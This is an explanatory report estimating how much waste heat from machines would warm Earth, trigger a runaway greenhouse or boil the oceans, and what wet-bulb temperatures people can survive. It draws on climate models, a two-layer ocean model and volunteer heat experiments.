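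Earth is more stable in three-dimensional models, which include winds, seasons and clouds. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, increased the sunlight on a simulated Earth and found that it could no longer reach a balance above about 375 W/m². Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, raised the sunlight in steps and followed the climate past the threshold. The runaway began at 375 W/m² with carbon dioxide in the air and at 400 W/m² without it. Eric Wolf and Brian Toon found in 2015 that Earth stayed stable up to 1.21 times present sunlight, according to *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026).

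| Model | Average sunlight at the threshold | Equivalent waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| ExoColumn (one-dimensional) | 364 W/m² | 9,000–10,000 TW |
| Leconte and colleagues (three-dimensional) | 375 W/m² | 12,000–14,000 TW |
| Chaverot and colleagues, with carbon dioxide (three-dimensional) | 375 W/m² | 12,000–14,000 TW |
| Chaverot and colleagues, without carbon dioxide (three-dimensional) | 400 W/m² | 21,000–24,000 TW |
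| Wolf and Toon (three-dimensional) | at least 412 W/m² | at least 25,000 TW |

Dry air explains most of the difference between the one-dimensional and three-dimensional results. Air rises near the equator, loses its moisture as rain and sinks over the subtropics, where it is too dry to block all the infrared from below. These dry regions can each emit more than 282 W/m², which raises the global average. In the simulations by Leconte and colleagues, the regions became drier as Earth warmed. To reproduce the effect of this dry air in a one-dimensional model, the team had to lower the model's relative humidity from 100% to about 45% near the threshold.

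Clouds, by contrast, hastened the runaway in Leconte and colleagues' model. As the planet warmed, they moved higher, where they trapped more heat than they reflected. Scientists had expected the clouds to thicken and reflect more sunlight, which would have delayed the runaway. When the team removed the feedbacks from clouds and ice, the runaway began only above 400 W/m².

Clouds are also the most likely reason the three-dimensional models disagree. Leconte and colleagues found the same direction of change under two different assumptions about cloud droplets, but they acknowledge that its exact strength depends on such assumptions. Their model and Wolf and Toon's also use different methods to calculate how moist air rises.

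The two results of 375 W/m² are not independent, because Chaverot and colleagues used a later version of the Leconte team's model. They also say that they were not trying to find the exact threshold. Their figure of 400 W/m² is of little use for predicting what would happen to Earth, because the real atmosphere contains carbon dioxide. On this evidence, a runaway would probably need at least 12,000 TW and possibly more than twice that. Nachtrieb and Smith's 430,000 TW for a surface at 100 °C is over 30 times the lower figure.

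The thresholds are also relevant to smaller amounts of warming. ExoColumn warms by about 37 °C for the equivalent of 17–19 W/m² of waste heat, or roughly 2 °C per W/m², more than twice the 0.86 °C per W/m² that λ = 1.16 implies. Much of the extra sensitivity probably appears close to the limit, so this average doesn't give a new figure for 12 °C of warming, but it is consistent with the evidence that λ shrinks as the planet warms.

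### How far waste heat resembles a brighter Sun

A joule of waste heat counts the same in a planet's total energy budget as a joule of absorbed sunlight. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* applies the same principle to tidal heat, which is produced inside a planet when its star's gravity squeezes and stretches it. The study adds this heat to the absorbed starlight and tests whether the total exceeds the limit for a runaway greenhouse. Tidal heat can therefore push a planet into a runaway greenhouse even if starlight alone would not.

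Clouds, however, can reflect sunlight but not heat that a machine has already released at the ground. In Chaverot and colleagues' simulation without carbon dioxide, the planet reflected about 20% of its sunlight when the runaway began and 45% later, as the clouds thickened. The 60 W/m² of extra sunlight therefore added about 48 W/m² at first but only 33 W/m² later. Machines that released 48 W/m² would keep adding all of it. The difference of 15 W/m² is larger than the planet's overall energy gain in this simulation, which was only about 12 W/m² once the surface had passed 390 K. Other things being equal, a runaway started by waste heat would be harder to slow down than one started by extra sunlight.

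Waste heat also differs from sunlight in its timing and the height at which it enters the atmosphere. The Sun heats the planet by day and most strongly in the tropics, while data centres and factories also run at night and through the polar winter. In a very moist atmosphere, water vapour absorbs much of the sunlight before it reaches the ground, but waste heat would still enter at the bottom. These differences should hardly affect the limit for saturated air, because the height from which infrared escapes no longer depends on surface conditions. They could affect where air rises, rain falls and clouds form.

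The location of the heat sources could increase or reduce the warming. Steiglechner's experiments suggest that heat released near the ice would warm the planet more than the same amount released elsewhere, although this difference would disappear once the ice had melted. Heat released in the dry subtropics might escape to space more easily, but it might equally weaken the sinking air that keeps those regions dry. Simulations of a brighter Sun cannot show which effect would be larger, because a brighter Sun heats every region in a fixed pattern.

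Modeling waste heat as a brighter Sun works well for estimating the total power but poorly for predicting the pattern of warming. In Steiglechner's small-scale experiments, moving the heat changed the warming by up to a quarter. Three-dimensional models differ by a factor of two on when the runaway greenhouse effect begins, so uncertainty about clouds and moist air is probably a bigger problem than using a brighter Sun.

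### The moist greenhouse

A planet can also lose its oceans without a runaway. Earth's upper atmosphere is now very dry because rising air passes through a cold layer, where most of its vapour freezes out. In a moist greenhouse, much more vapour gets through. Ultraviolet radiation splits it into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen is light enough to escape to space. The usual threshold for a moist greenhouse is about 3 grams of vapour per kilogram of air in the upper atmosphere.

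Models differ on whether this would happen before a runaway. *Climate sensitivity to ozone* (2019) reports that Wolf and Toon's simulations reached the criterion at a solar strength of 1,620 W/m², or about 405 W/m² averaged over the globe. This is equivalent to adding 23,000–26,000 TW of waste heat. Wolf and Toon also considered a lower threshold of 1,531 W/m² (15,000–17,000 TW), at which the climate was most sensitive to further heating.

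*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* describes newer simulations with 20% more sunlight than today. Two of them came close to 350 K (77 °C), the temperature at which some one-dimensional calculations put the start of a moist greenhouse. The one with 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide had 1.2 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air at the top of the atmosphere, and the one with 180 parts per million had about 0.2 grams. Both values are below the usual criterion for a moist greenhouse.

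Leconte and colleagues found that the upper atmosphere in their model stayed too cold and dry for rapid water loss until the runaway greenhouse began. But the model leaves out ozone, which absorbs sunlight and warms the real upper atmosphere. Warmer air there could let more water vapour through, so their result doesn't rule out a moist greenhouse on Earth.

The question has little bearing on human survival. At the usual criterion, hydrogen escapes so slowly that the oceans would take billions of years to disappear. Even with a much wetter upper atmosphere, the loss would take hundreds of millions of years, and no stored fuel supply is likely to last that long. People would already have died by the time a moist greenhouse began, because it requires an average temperature of roughly 57–77 °C, compared with 27 °C at the benchmark of 12 °C of warming. In Leconte and colleagues' simulation of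 Earth just before the runaway, land surfaces could reach about 100 °C while the seas remained much cooler.

### Whether the climate would recover

If the waste heat stopped before a runaway began, most of the warming would fade. Steiglechner tested this by switching off all the waste heat in 2130, after it had warmed his model by about 0.16 °C. The temperature began to fall immediately, and 120 years later only 6% of the warming remained. Sea ice around Antarctica recovered more slowly. The Atlantic circulation, which the heat had weakened, temporarily became stronger than in a run without the waste heat.

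Recovery from 12 °C of warming would be less complete. The planet would still lose its extra heat, but lost ice sheets would take thousands of years to regrow, and carbon dioxide from thawed soils would sustain some of the warming.

A runaway is harder to reverse. In their simulation without carbon dioxide or continents, Chaverot and colleagues let the surface heat up to 369 K (96 °C) and then dimmed the Sun. Reducing the sunlight from 400 to 375 W/m² did not cool the planet, even though it had been stable at 375 W/m² before the runaway, because the thick clouds and vapour retained heat. At 350 W/m² the vapour condensed, and the climate returned to the same temperate state as before.

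This suggests that shutting down a few power stations would not stop a runaway, because the extra sunlight in the simulation had to fall by somewhere between two-fifths and five-sixths before the planet recovered. Stopping all the machines would return the planet to its natural 340 W/m², which is low enough for recovery in this model. With carbon dioxide in the air, the runaway began at 25 W/m² less sunlight. If the recovery point fell by the same amount, it would lie between 325 and 350 W/m², and today's sunlight might be too strong for the planet to cool.

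The experiment also started from an early stage, when nearly all of an Earth-sized ocean was still liquid. Once all the water had evaporated, the planet would have a thick steam atmosphere and clouds mainly on its night side, where they trap heat but reflect no sunlight. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026), an overview that draws on Chaverot and colleagues' work, describes a runaway as hard to reverse for this kind of reason. The steam could still condense if the planet cooled enough, but any hydrogen that had escaped to space would be permanently lost.

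## How fast the surface would warm and what boiling the oceans would take

Waste heat of 7,100 TW would eventually warm the planet by 12 °C, but the last degree would take centuries because the oceans absorb so much heat. Warming the planet by 12 °C within three years would take about 21,500 TW, three times as much. Even at that power, evaporating the oceans would take more than 5,000 years if all the heat stayed in the water.

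### The ocean as two layers

Heat capacity is the energy it takes to warm something by 1°C. For a cubic metre of seawater it is about 4.1 million joules, according to *Improved Representation of Ocean Heat Content in Energy Balance Models* (2019). For a cubic metre of air it is only about 1,200 joules.

Wind and waves stir the top of the ocean, known as the mixed layer, so it warms almost as a single body. Heat passes from there into the deep ocean much more slowly. Many climate scientists therefore use a model with just two layers, such as the one that Held, Winton and colleagues (2010) describe in *Probing the Fast and Slow Components of Global Warming*. With waste heat as the cause of the warming, its two equations are:

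C₁ × dΔT/dt = Q − λΔT − γ(ΔT − D)

C₂ × dD/dt = γ(ΔT − D)

ΔT is the warming of the surface and D is the warming of the deep ocean. Q is the waste heat per square metre and λ is the feedback parameter, 1.16 W/m² per °C, as in the equilibrium formula. The other three symbols describe the ocean:

- C₁ is the heat capacity of the upper layer, 7.3 watt-years per square metre per °C. (A watt-year is one watt for a year, or about 32 million joules.) It includes the air and the land, which add little.
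- C₂ is the heat capacity of the deep layer, 91 in the same units.
- γ is the rate at which heat passes between the layers, 0.74 W/m² for each degree of difference between them.

In the first equation, the upper layer gains the waste heat, loses some of it to space and passes some to the deep layer. In the second, the deep layer gains the heat passed down. Once both layers have warmed equally, heat stops flowing between them and the first equation reduces to the equilibrium formula, ΔT = Q/λ.

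The ocean values come from *Transient Climate Response in a Two-Layer Energy-Balance Model. Part I* (Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues, 2013), which fitted the equations to a set of detailed climate models. They are averages, listed in *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo* (2024), that leave out one model with an unusually large deep ocean. C₁ corresponds to a mixed layer about 76 metres deep, and C₂ to about 950 metres of deeper water.

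The real ocean averages about 3,700 metres deep. *Why is the earth not burning?* (2011) estimates that warming all of it by 1 °C would take 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules, nearly a year's worth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Warming the model's two layers by the same amount would take less than a third of that energy. The deepest water exchanges heat with the surface too slowly to have much effect in the 150-year simulations the team used, so the model probably underestimates how long the final stage of warming takes.

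### Warming at 21,500 TW and at 7,100 TW

If the waste heat starts suddenly and then stays constant, the equations have an exact solution. With the values above, and t in years, it is:

ΔT = (Q/λ) × (1 − 0.60e^(−t/3.8) − 0.40e^(−t/204))

About 60% of the eventual warming occurs with a time constant of 3.8 years, and the other 40% with a time constant of about two centuries.

At 42 W/m², or about 21,500 TW, each square metre receives 42 watt-years of heat in a year. The upper layer needs 7.3 watt-years per square metre to warm by 1 °C, so it starts to warm at 42 ÷ 7.3, or nearly 6 °C a year. The warming slows as the surface loses more heat to space and to the deep ocean, but the surface still warms by 12 °C in three years. At 14 W/m², or about 7,100 TW, the same equations give a third as much warming at every date.

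| Time after the heat starts | Warming at 42 W/m² (°C) | Warming at 14 W/m² (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 20.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 years | 24.7 | 8.2 |
| 100 years | 27.2 | 9.1 |
| 300 years | 32.8 | 10.9 |
| Eventually | 36.2 | 12.1 |

The weaker heating warms the surface by 7 °C in ten years but takes more than 800 years to reach 12 °C. A planet that receives an extra 42 W/m² may have no stable climate, so the later figures for that level of heating are not forecasts.

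The early figures are more certain because about 70% of the heat stays in the upper layer over the first three years at 42 W/m². Even if the planet radiated none of the heat to space, warming after three years would be 15 °C instead of 12 °C, so uncertainty about feedbacks has little effect on the estimate.

Held and colleagues saw a similar fast response when they suddenly doubled the carbon dioxide in a full climate model. The surface warmed by about 1.5 °C with a time constant of about four years, then stayed almost level until year 70, although one of the four runs showed no clear plateau. The model's eventual warming was about 3.4 °C. A two-layer model predicts a slow rise instead of a plateau, and the team suspected that a weakening Atlantic circulation had slowed the warming.

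### How much power quick warming needs

The same solution gives the constant power needed to warm the planet by 12 °C within a chosen time:

| Time to reach 12 °C | Waste heat | Multiple of today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 51,000 TW | 2,500 |
| 3 years | 21,500 TW | 1,100 |
| 10 years | 12,500 TW | 620 |
| 50 years | 10,500 TW | 520 |
| 100 years | 9,500 TW | 470 |
| No time limit | 7,100 TW | 350 |

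By coincidence, the power for three years is the same as the equilibrium figure from the formula without feedbacks.

For any date within a human lifetime, the power needed is therefore above 9,500 TW. In the table, it falls by only about a sixth between 10 and 50 years, when the upper layer has almost finished its fast response and the deep ocean has hardly begun to warm.

The deep ocean's uptake of heat is the main uncertainty over those decades. Geoffroy and colleagues found values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9 in their twelve models, and *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026) notes that researchers have no standard procedure for calculating γ from a climate model. Across that range, it would take between about 10,000 and 12,500 TW to warm the surface by 12 °C once its fast response was complete. Geoffroy and colleagues fitted their equations to a sudden quadrupling of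 carbon dioxide, which adds about 7 W/m² of forcing, so applying them to 14 W/m² is a moderate extrapolation and to 42 W/m² a large one. Strong heating from above might weaken the mixing between the layers, because warm water floats, and the surface would then warm faster.

A real economy would add thousands of terawatts gradually. If its power grew by a steady percentage each year, the surface warming at any time would be a fixed fraction of the warming that the current power would eventually cause. At 15% growth a year, the rate in Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation, that fraction is 40%. Warming would reach 12 °C when power had risen to about 17,600 TW, about six and a half years after it passed 7,100 TW, the level that would eventually cause that much warming. If power doubled every year, the fraction would be 17%, and warming would reach 12 °C at about 42,500 TW, two and a half years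 after power passed 7,100 TW.

The ocean therefore offers little protection against fast growth, and it masks how much warming is still to come. In the 15% case, an economy that stopped growing at 12 °C of warming would already be releasing enough heat to warm the planet by about 30 °C.

### What happens if the heat stops

The surface also cools more slowly after longer heating. After three years at 42 W/m², the deep layer would have warmed by less than 0.2 °C. If the machines then stopped, nearly all of the surface warming would disappear within about 15 years.

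After a thousand years of heating at 14 W/m², the surface and the deep ocean would both be about 12 °C warmer. If the heating then stopped, the surface would cool quickly at first, but heat from the deep ocean would keep it nearly 5 °C above its original temperature, and this remaining warmth would take centuries to fade.

Held and colleagues tested this kind of recovery by suddenly removing all human influences on the climate in their model. When they did this in 2100, about 0.4 °C of warming remained after the fast cooling. When they kept the influences constant for another two centuries and removed them in 2300, about 1.4 °C remained.

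### Why land needs separate treatment

Land stores much less heat than the sea. Climate modellers often describe a surface by its thermal inertia, which measures how strongly it resists a change in temperature. Chaverot and colleagues used a value nine times higher for ocean than for continents, so the same flow of heat would warm the land surface about nine times as much as the sea surface in a given time.

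Air blowing in from the sea holds back warming on land. Held and colleagues ran their model with twentieth-century human influences on climate but kept sea temperatures from responding, and the global average temperature changed by less than 0.1 °C. Those influences were much weaker than 14 W/m² and acted on the whole planet, so the result cannot be scaled up directly to machines that release all their heat on land. But it shows that a widespread heat source warms the land little while the sea stays cool.

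A rough calculation shows how much more the air might warm if the heat were concentrated on land. The air above each square metre of ground weighs about 10 tonnes and takes about 10 million joules to warm by 1 °C. If machines released 7,100 TW on land alone, the average of 48 W/m² would warm that air by about 0.4 °C a day. Air that took a week to cross a continent could warm by up to 3 °C. At 21,500 TW, it could warm by up to 9 °C. Both figures are upper limits because the air would lose some of the heat to space on the way.

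This extra warmth would appear within weeks, regardless of the ocean, and would add to the global warming. People downwind of the largest industrial regions would therefore be in danger sooner than the global average suggests. Land also usually warms more than the sea, but the 12 °C benchmark already allows for that separate effect, so counting it again would exaggerate the danger.

### The energy needed to boil the oceans

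The oceans contain 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, the figure that Citron and Stewart (2022) use in *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth*. The energy needed to turn all of it into steam has two parts:

1. Warming the water from its average of about 4 °C to 100 °C takes about 4,000 joules per kilogram for each degree, or 0.38 million joules per kilogram. For the whole ocean, this comes to 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules.
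2. Turning water at 100 °C into steam takes another 2.26 million joules per kilogram, or 3.2 × 10²⁷ joules for the whole ocean.

Heating the oceans to 100 °C and boiling them away would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, about six million times the energy humanity used in 2025. Vaporisation accounts for about 85% of this, so boiling away the water once it reached 100 °C would take nearly six times as much heat as warming it to that temperature.

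The total energy hardly depends on the temperature at which the water evaporates, because water that evaporates at a lower temperature needs less warming first but more energy to vaporise. *Interior Structures and Tidal Heating in the TRAPPIST-1 Planets* (2017) uses 2.425 million joules per kilogram to vaporise water, a value suited to water at about 30 °C. With that figure, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules.

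Dividing the energy by the power gives the time needed if all of the heat stayed in the water:

| Power | Time to warm all the water to 100 °C | Time to turn it all into steam |
|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (today's energy use) | 850,000 years | 5.9 million years |
| 21,500 TW | 800 years | 5,500 years |
| 120,000 TW (absorbed sunlight) | 140 years | 1,000 years |
| 430,000 TW (Nachtrieb and Smith's limit) | 40 years | 270 years |
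| 12 million TW | 1.4 years | 10 years |

Boiling the oceans in ten years would therefore take about 100 times as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun.

The times in the first two rows are far too short because they assume that no heat escapes. At 20 TW, the planet would warm by a few hundredths of a degree and then radiate the added heat to space, so the oceans would never boil. At 21,500 TW, a steamy atmosphere could still radiate most or all of the added heat. The assumption becomes reasonable at much higher powers, because the outgoing-radiation limit caps what the planet can radiate at about 21,000 TW more than the sunlight it absorbs now.

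Near the runaway threshold, the oceans would evaporate very slowly. In the simulation by Chaverot and colleagues, the planet gained at most about 25 W/m² more than it lost, and later only about 12 W/m². At those rates, evaporating the whole ocean would take roughly 9,000 to 19,000 years. In the simulation, about 15 metres of water, averaged over the planet, took more than a century to evaporate. At that pace, an Earth-sized ocean, which would be about 2,700 metres deep if spread evenly, would last more than 18,000 years.

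A complete runaway would need more energy than boiling the oceans. According to *The Runaway Greenhouse*, the warming stops only when the surface reaches about 1,400 K (1,130 °C) and glows at wavelengths that pass through water vapour. Heating the steam to that temperature would take nearly as much energy as producing it.

### Why the sea would not boil at 100 °C

A heated ocean raises its own boiling point, because its steam adds to the pressure on the water. As *The Runaway Greenhouse* explains, once the sea surface reached 100 °C, the steam above it would exert as much pressure as all of today's air. That would double the total pressure and raise the boiling point to about 120 °C.

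The boiling point would stay ahead of the water up to 374 °C, the critical temperature, above which liquid water and steam are no longer distinct. If the whole ocean evaporated, Chaverot and colleagues calculate, the steam would press on the surface with 273 bar, or about 270 times the pressure of today's atmosphere. Comparing this with the pressure of steam at lower temperatures shows how little of the ocean would have evaporated by then:

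| Temperature of the sea surface | Pressure of the steam | Share of the ocean evaporated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 1 bar | 0.4% |
| 200 °C | 16 bar | 6% |
| 300 °C | 86 bar | 31% |
| 374 °C | 221 bar | 81% |

The sea surface could reach 100 °C long before the oceans boiled away. Heating the upper layer from 15 °C to 100 °C takes about 620 watt-years per square metre, and evaporating the first 10 metres of water takes about 740 more. If waste heat equalled absorbed sunlight, the surface could reach 100 °C within about a decade, while more than 99% of the water was still liquid and most of the deep ocean was still cold.

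Large asteroids may have vaporised Earth's oceans early in its history. Citron and Stewart estimate that this would take an asteroid more than 700 km across, while earlier studies had suggested 350–440 km. Such an impact would surround the planet with vaporised rock at 1,500 K or more, which would heat the sea from above. The surface would then stay uninhabitable for thousands of years, partly because the outgoing-radiation limit would slow cooling. If the steam could lose only about 42 W/m² more than it gained from the Sun, it would take roughly 5,500 years to condense and cool.

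### What this means for literally boiling oceans

Waste heat would kill people long before it could boil the oceans. Evaporating all their water over 80 years would take about 1.5 million TW. Machines running at that power would warm the upper ocean by 12 °C in their first 11 days.

Steady growth in power use would shorten the time between 12 °C of warming and the loss of the oceans, but the warming would still come first. If power use grew 15% a year and hardly any heat escaped by the end, the last of the ocean would evaporate about 50 years after warming reached 12 °C. Power use would by then have passed 16 million TW, more than 900 times its level at 12 °C of warming. That growth would require machines that could keep running and building more machines in a high-pressure atmosphere of steam at hundreds of degrees.

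## How much heat people can survive

Global warming of 12 °C would expose most people, in a typical year, to heat that can kill a healthy adult at rest within hours. Experiments on volunteers suggest that serious danger would begin at about 6 °C of warming. Neither amount would directly kill everyone, because cooler regions, high ground and air-conditioned buildings would remain.

### The 35 °C limit

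A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose all of it to keep their core temperature near 37 °C. Blood carries the heat to the skin, which must be cooler than the core for heat to flow outwards and normally stays at or below 35 °C. The skin loses heat by warming cooler air, by emitting infrared radiation and by evaporating sweat. When the surroundings are hotter than the skin, the air and infrared radiation heat the skin instead, and only evaporating sweat cools it.

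Sweat can cool the skin no further than the wet-bulb temperature. Air at 45 °C and 20% humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 25 °C, so sweating works well. At 38 °C and 82% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is 35 °C. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, argue that nobody can adapt to such air for long. The second law of thermodynamics prevents a body from losing heat to surroundings whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than the body's temperature, even if the body is wet and in a strong wind.

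The human body can store heat for a few hours, so the limit depends on how long the heat lasts. Sherwood and Huber put the limit at a wet-bulb peak of 35 °C lasting six hours, and say this could be "a degree or two off". Nights would bring little relief, because in today's most humid heatwaves the wet-bulb temperature falls by only 2–3 °C overnight and the next day's peak is usually within 1 °C of the previous day's.

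The 35 °C wet-bulb limit is generous because it assumes a person who is naked, soaked with water, in the shade, in a gale and doing no work. Lu and Romps (2023), in *Is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C the correct threshold for human survivability?*, used a fuller model of the body with realistic wind. They found that 35 °C lies between the point where a person can no longer keep a healthy core temperature and the point where the person dies.

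### From global warming to local extremes

The 12 °C benchmark depends on how the hottest, most humid hours of the year change as the planet warms, because a higher average temperature doesn't kill people directly. Sherwood and Huber first mapped these peaks for 1999–2008. The most common yearly maximum over land was a wet-bulb temperature of 26–27 °C, and the highest anywhere was about 31 °C. Hot deserts were no worse than rainforests, because desert air is so dry. Storms probably set this upper limit. When air near the ground becomes warm and moist enough, it rises and forms storms that cool the surface.

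A warmer atmosphere raises that ceiling. In Sherwood and Huber's climate model, the yearly peaks rose by 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the planet as a whole. Two divisions then give the warming needed:

- The peaks have to rise by about 5 °C for the worst places to exceed 35 °C, which takes 5 ÷ 0.75, or about 7 °C of global warming.
- They have to rise by 8.5 °C for the most common yearly peak to reach 35 °C, which takes about 11 °C.

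Sherwood and Huber conclude that zones of intolerable heat would cover the homes of most of today's population at 11–12 °C.

The paper's baseline is the decade 1999–2008, which was already about 0.8 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, so its 12 °C of warming is nearly 13 °C above the pre-industrial climate. If today's human-caused climate forcing continued, reaching that temperature would take about 6,000 TW of waste heat, instead of the 5,500 TW needed for 12 °C above pre-industrial. This correction is no larger than the gap between the paper's figures of 11 °C and 12 °C.

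Greenhouse gases have used up about 0.5 °C of the margin since that decade. If greenhouse warming reached 3 °C above pre-industrial levels, it would use up about 2 °C of the margin, leaving 9–10 °C for waste heat to supply.

The first lethal zones may appear earlier than Sherwood and Huber calculated. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that in later, more complete climate models, the first 35 °C events occur at 3–4 °C of warming, around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia, though not every year. According to *The emergence of heat and humidity too severe for human tolerance*, a few coastal weather stations have already recorded 35 °C. Those conditions lasted only an hour or two, and Sherwood and Huber's data, which gave one value every six hours for a large area, would easily have missed them.

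Heat from nearby machines would raise the wet-bulb temperature less than the air temperature. The wet-bulb temperature follows the total energy in the air, including the energy held in water vapour. In hot, humid air, raising the wet-bulb temperature by 1 °C takes about five times as much energy as raising the air temperature by 1 °C. Waste heat of 7,100 TW could locally warm air crossing a continent by up to 3 °C, but this would add only about 0.6 °C to the wet-bulb temperature.

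### Experiments on volunteers

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University were the first to test the 35 °C limit on people (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*). Volunteers in a climate chamber did tasks about as demanding as everyday chores while the team raised the heat or humidity in steps. A volunteer's core temperature stayed level at first, then began to climb when the body could no longer lose heat as fast as it gained it. Physiologists call this uncompensable heat stress.

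In humid air, the volunteers' core temperature began to climb at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.6 °C. In hotter, drier air, it began to climb at lower wet-bulb temperatures. The hotter air passed more heat into their skin, but they did not sweat significantly more.

The Penn State project recruits young, healthy people. In a related study, *Utility of the Heat Index in defining the upper limits*, 27 of them each completed two to six trials. They had normal blood pressure, did not smoke and took no medicine that affects temperature control. *Why not 35°C?* adds that the project's volunteers were not acclimatised to heat, so people used to a hot climate might do somewhat better. Older people would do worse, according to the Penn State Institute of Energy and the Environment.

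A rise in core temperature over an hour or two does not necessarily lead to heatstroke, so Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, tested longer exposures. They measured the point at which core temperature began to climb steadily in 12 volunteers, then exposed them to constant conditions on either side of it for up to nine hours. In the hotter exposure, at 42 °C and 57% humidity (a wet-bulb temperature of about 34 °C), core temperatures rose throughout, and the team projected that they would reach the level of heatstroke within ten hours. The University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* reports that many of the volunteers could not finish. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C, core temperatures still rose, but so slowly that heatstroke would have taken more than a day.

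The largest of these trials went up to the theoretical limit. In *Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) of Xi'an University of Science and Technology exposed 126 young adults to wet-bulb temperatures of 32–35 °C, although only 36 completed trials at every level. Participants sat reading or working at a computer in T-shirts and trousers and drank a warm salt solution. They stayed for eight hours at 32 and 33 °C, and lasted between 2.8 and eight hours at 34 and 35 °C. The team was studying white blood cell counts, which rose faster once core temperature passed about 38 °C, an early sign of strain.

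Some healthy young people can therefore spend a working day very close to the theoretical limit. The people who did so had help they would not have in a heatwave, including a nurse, plenty to drink and short toilet breaks in a cool room.

Researchers cannot ethically test how much heat kills people. The Xi'an team stopped a session when a volunteer's core temperature reached 39 °C, whereas death from heatstroke is almost certain above 43 °C. The volunteers went home to recover, while people in a heatwave may start the next day overheated. Most volunteers were also too young and healthy to represent the people who die first. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that people died in the European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010 at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C. The United Nations University puts excess deaths from heat at about 500,000 a year over the past two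 decades.

### Calculated limits of survival

Models of the body can simulate heat exposure beyond the point where an experiment has to stop. In *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023) calculated the conditions in which a woman resting in the shade would reach a core temperature of 43 °C after six hours. Unlike the 35 °C limit, their model accounts for the limit on how much a person can sweat.

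| Relative humidity | Limit for younger women: wet-bulb (air temperature) | Limit for women over 65: wet-bulb (air temperature) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.8 °C (53.2 °C) | 21.9 °C (46.4 °C) |
| 25% | 31.3 °C (49.9 °C) | 27.8 °C (45.4 °C) |
| 50% | 33.6 °C (43.3 °C) | 32.6 °C (42.1 °C) |
| 75% | 34.0 °C (38.0 °C) | 33.4 °C (37.4 °C) |
| 100% | 34.3 °C (34.3 °C) | 34.0 °C (34.0 °C) |

In humid air, these limits are within about 2 °C of Sherwood and Huber's. In very dry air they are far lower, because the air can evaporate sweat faster than anyone can produce it. Older people sweat less, so they reach that point sooner. A single wet-bulb threshold therefore underestimates the danger in deserts.

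Vanos and colleagues also calculated how much activity a person could sustain without overheating. When relative humidity was above 75%, young adults could not safely do any activity once the air reached about 35.5 °C, and older adults could not once it reached 34 °C. A region where people can survive at rest can therefore still be too hot for them to farm or build.

The model covers only heatstroke, not deaths from heart or kidney failure, which are also common in heatwaves. It also assumes that nobody is ill and that conditions stay constant for the six hours. In *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024) made an independent check using a model developed for the US Army. They calculated which combinations of heat and humidity would raise core temperature to about 38 °C within six hours of minimal activity. Their limits ran from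 34 °C at 95% humidity (a wet-bulb temperature of about 33 °C) to 50 °C at 5% humidity (wet-bulb about 21 °C).

The Australian National University's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) describes a study of six heatwaves, including those in Phoenix in 2023 and Mecca in 2024, that found conditions people could not survive by such standards. Most residents of those cities did survive. The standards apply to someone who stays in the heat without cooling, which most people don't do.

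### What the lower limits do to the 12 °C benchmark

The figures of 31 °C and 35 °C answer different questions. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C, a healthy young adult slowly starts to overheat. Between 34 and 35 °C, the same person could die in an afternoon. Sherwood and Huber's method can convert each limit into global warming, measured from 1999–2008:

| Wet-bulb temperature | Effect on a young adult in humid air | Global warming at which the most common yearly peak reaches it |
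|---|---|---|
| 31 °C | Core temperature starts to climb | 6 °C |
| 34 °C | Death after about six hours, in the model by Vanos and colleagues | 10 °C |
| 35 °C | No heat loss possible, even in ideal conditions | 11 °C |

The 12 °C benchmark is therefore slightly too high a threshold for mass death among people without cooling, and much too high for danger. At about 600 TW per degree, warming of 6 °C would take about 3,600 TW, half the power needed for 12 °C.

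*Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) applied the Penn State limits to detailed climate projections. With 4 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, people would spend 1,080 billion person-hours a year in uncompensable heat, compared with 5.6 billion under the 35 °C limit. About 2.7 billion people would face the equivalent of at least a week of days in uncompensable heat each year, and 364 million would face three months. The port of Al Hudaydah in Yemen would spend 2,400 hours a year above the Penn State limits.

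The number of hours above the limit doesn't measure how many people would die, because most of those hours would be only slightly above it and people would spend many of them indoors or resting. But some people would still have to work outdoors during those three months to grow food and repair power lines.

### Cooler places and seasons

High ground offers some protection because the wet-bulb temperature in humid air falls by roughly 3–4 °C per kilometre of height. A plateau at 2,000 metres would stay well below the limit when the nearby coast exceeded it. Sherwood and Huber found that, outside the high latitudes, most places with mild yearly peaks in wet-bulb temperature lie above 650 metres. Vanos and colleagues calculated that the Ethiopian highlands and the Andes are among the regions where people can safely be most active in warm weather today.

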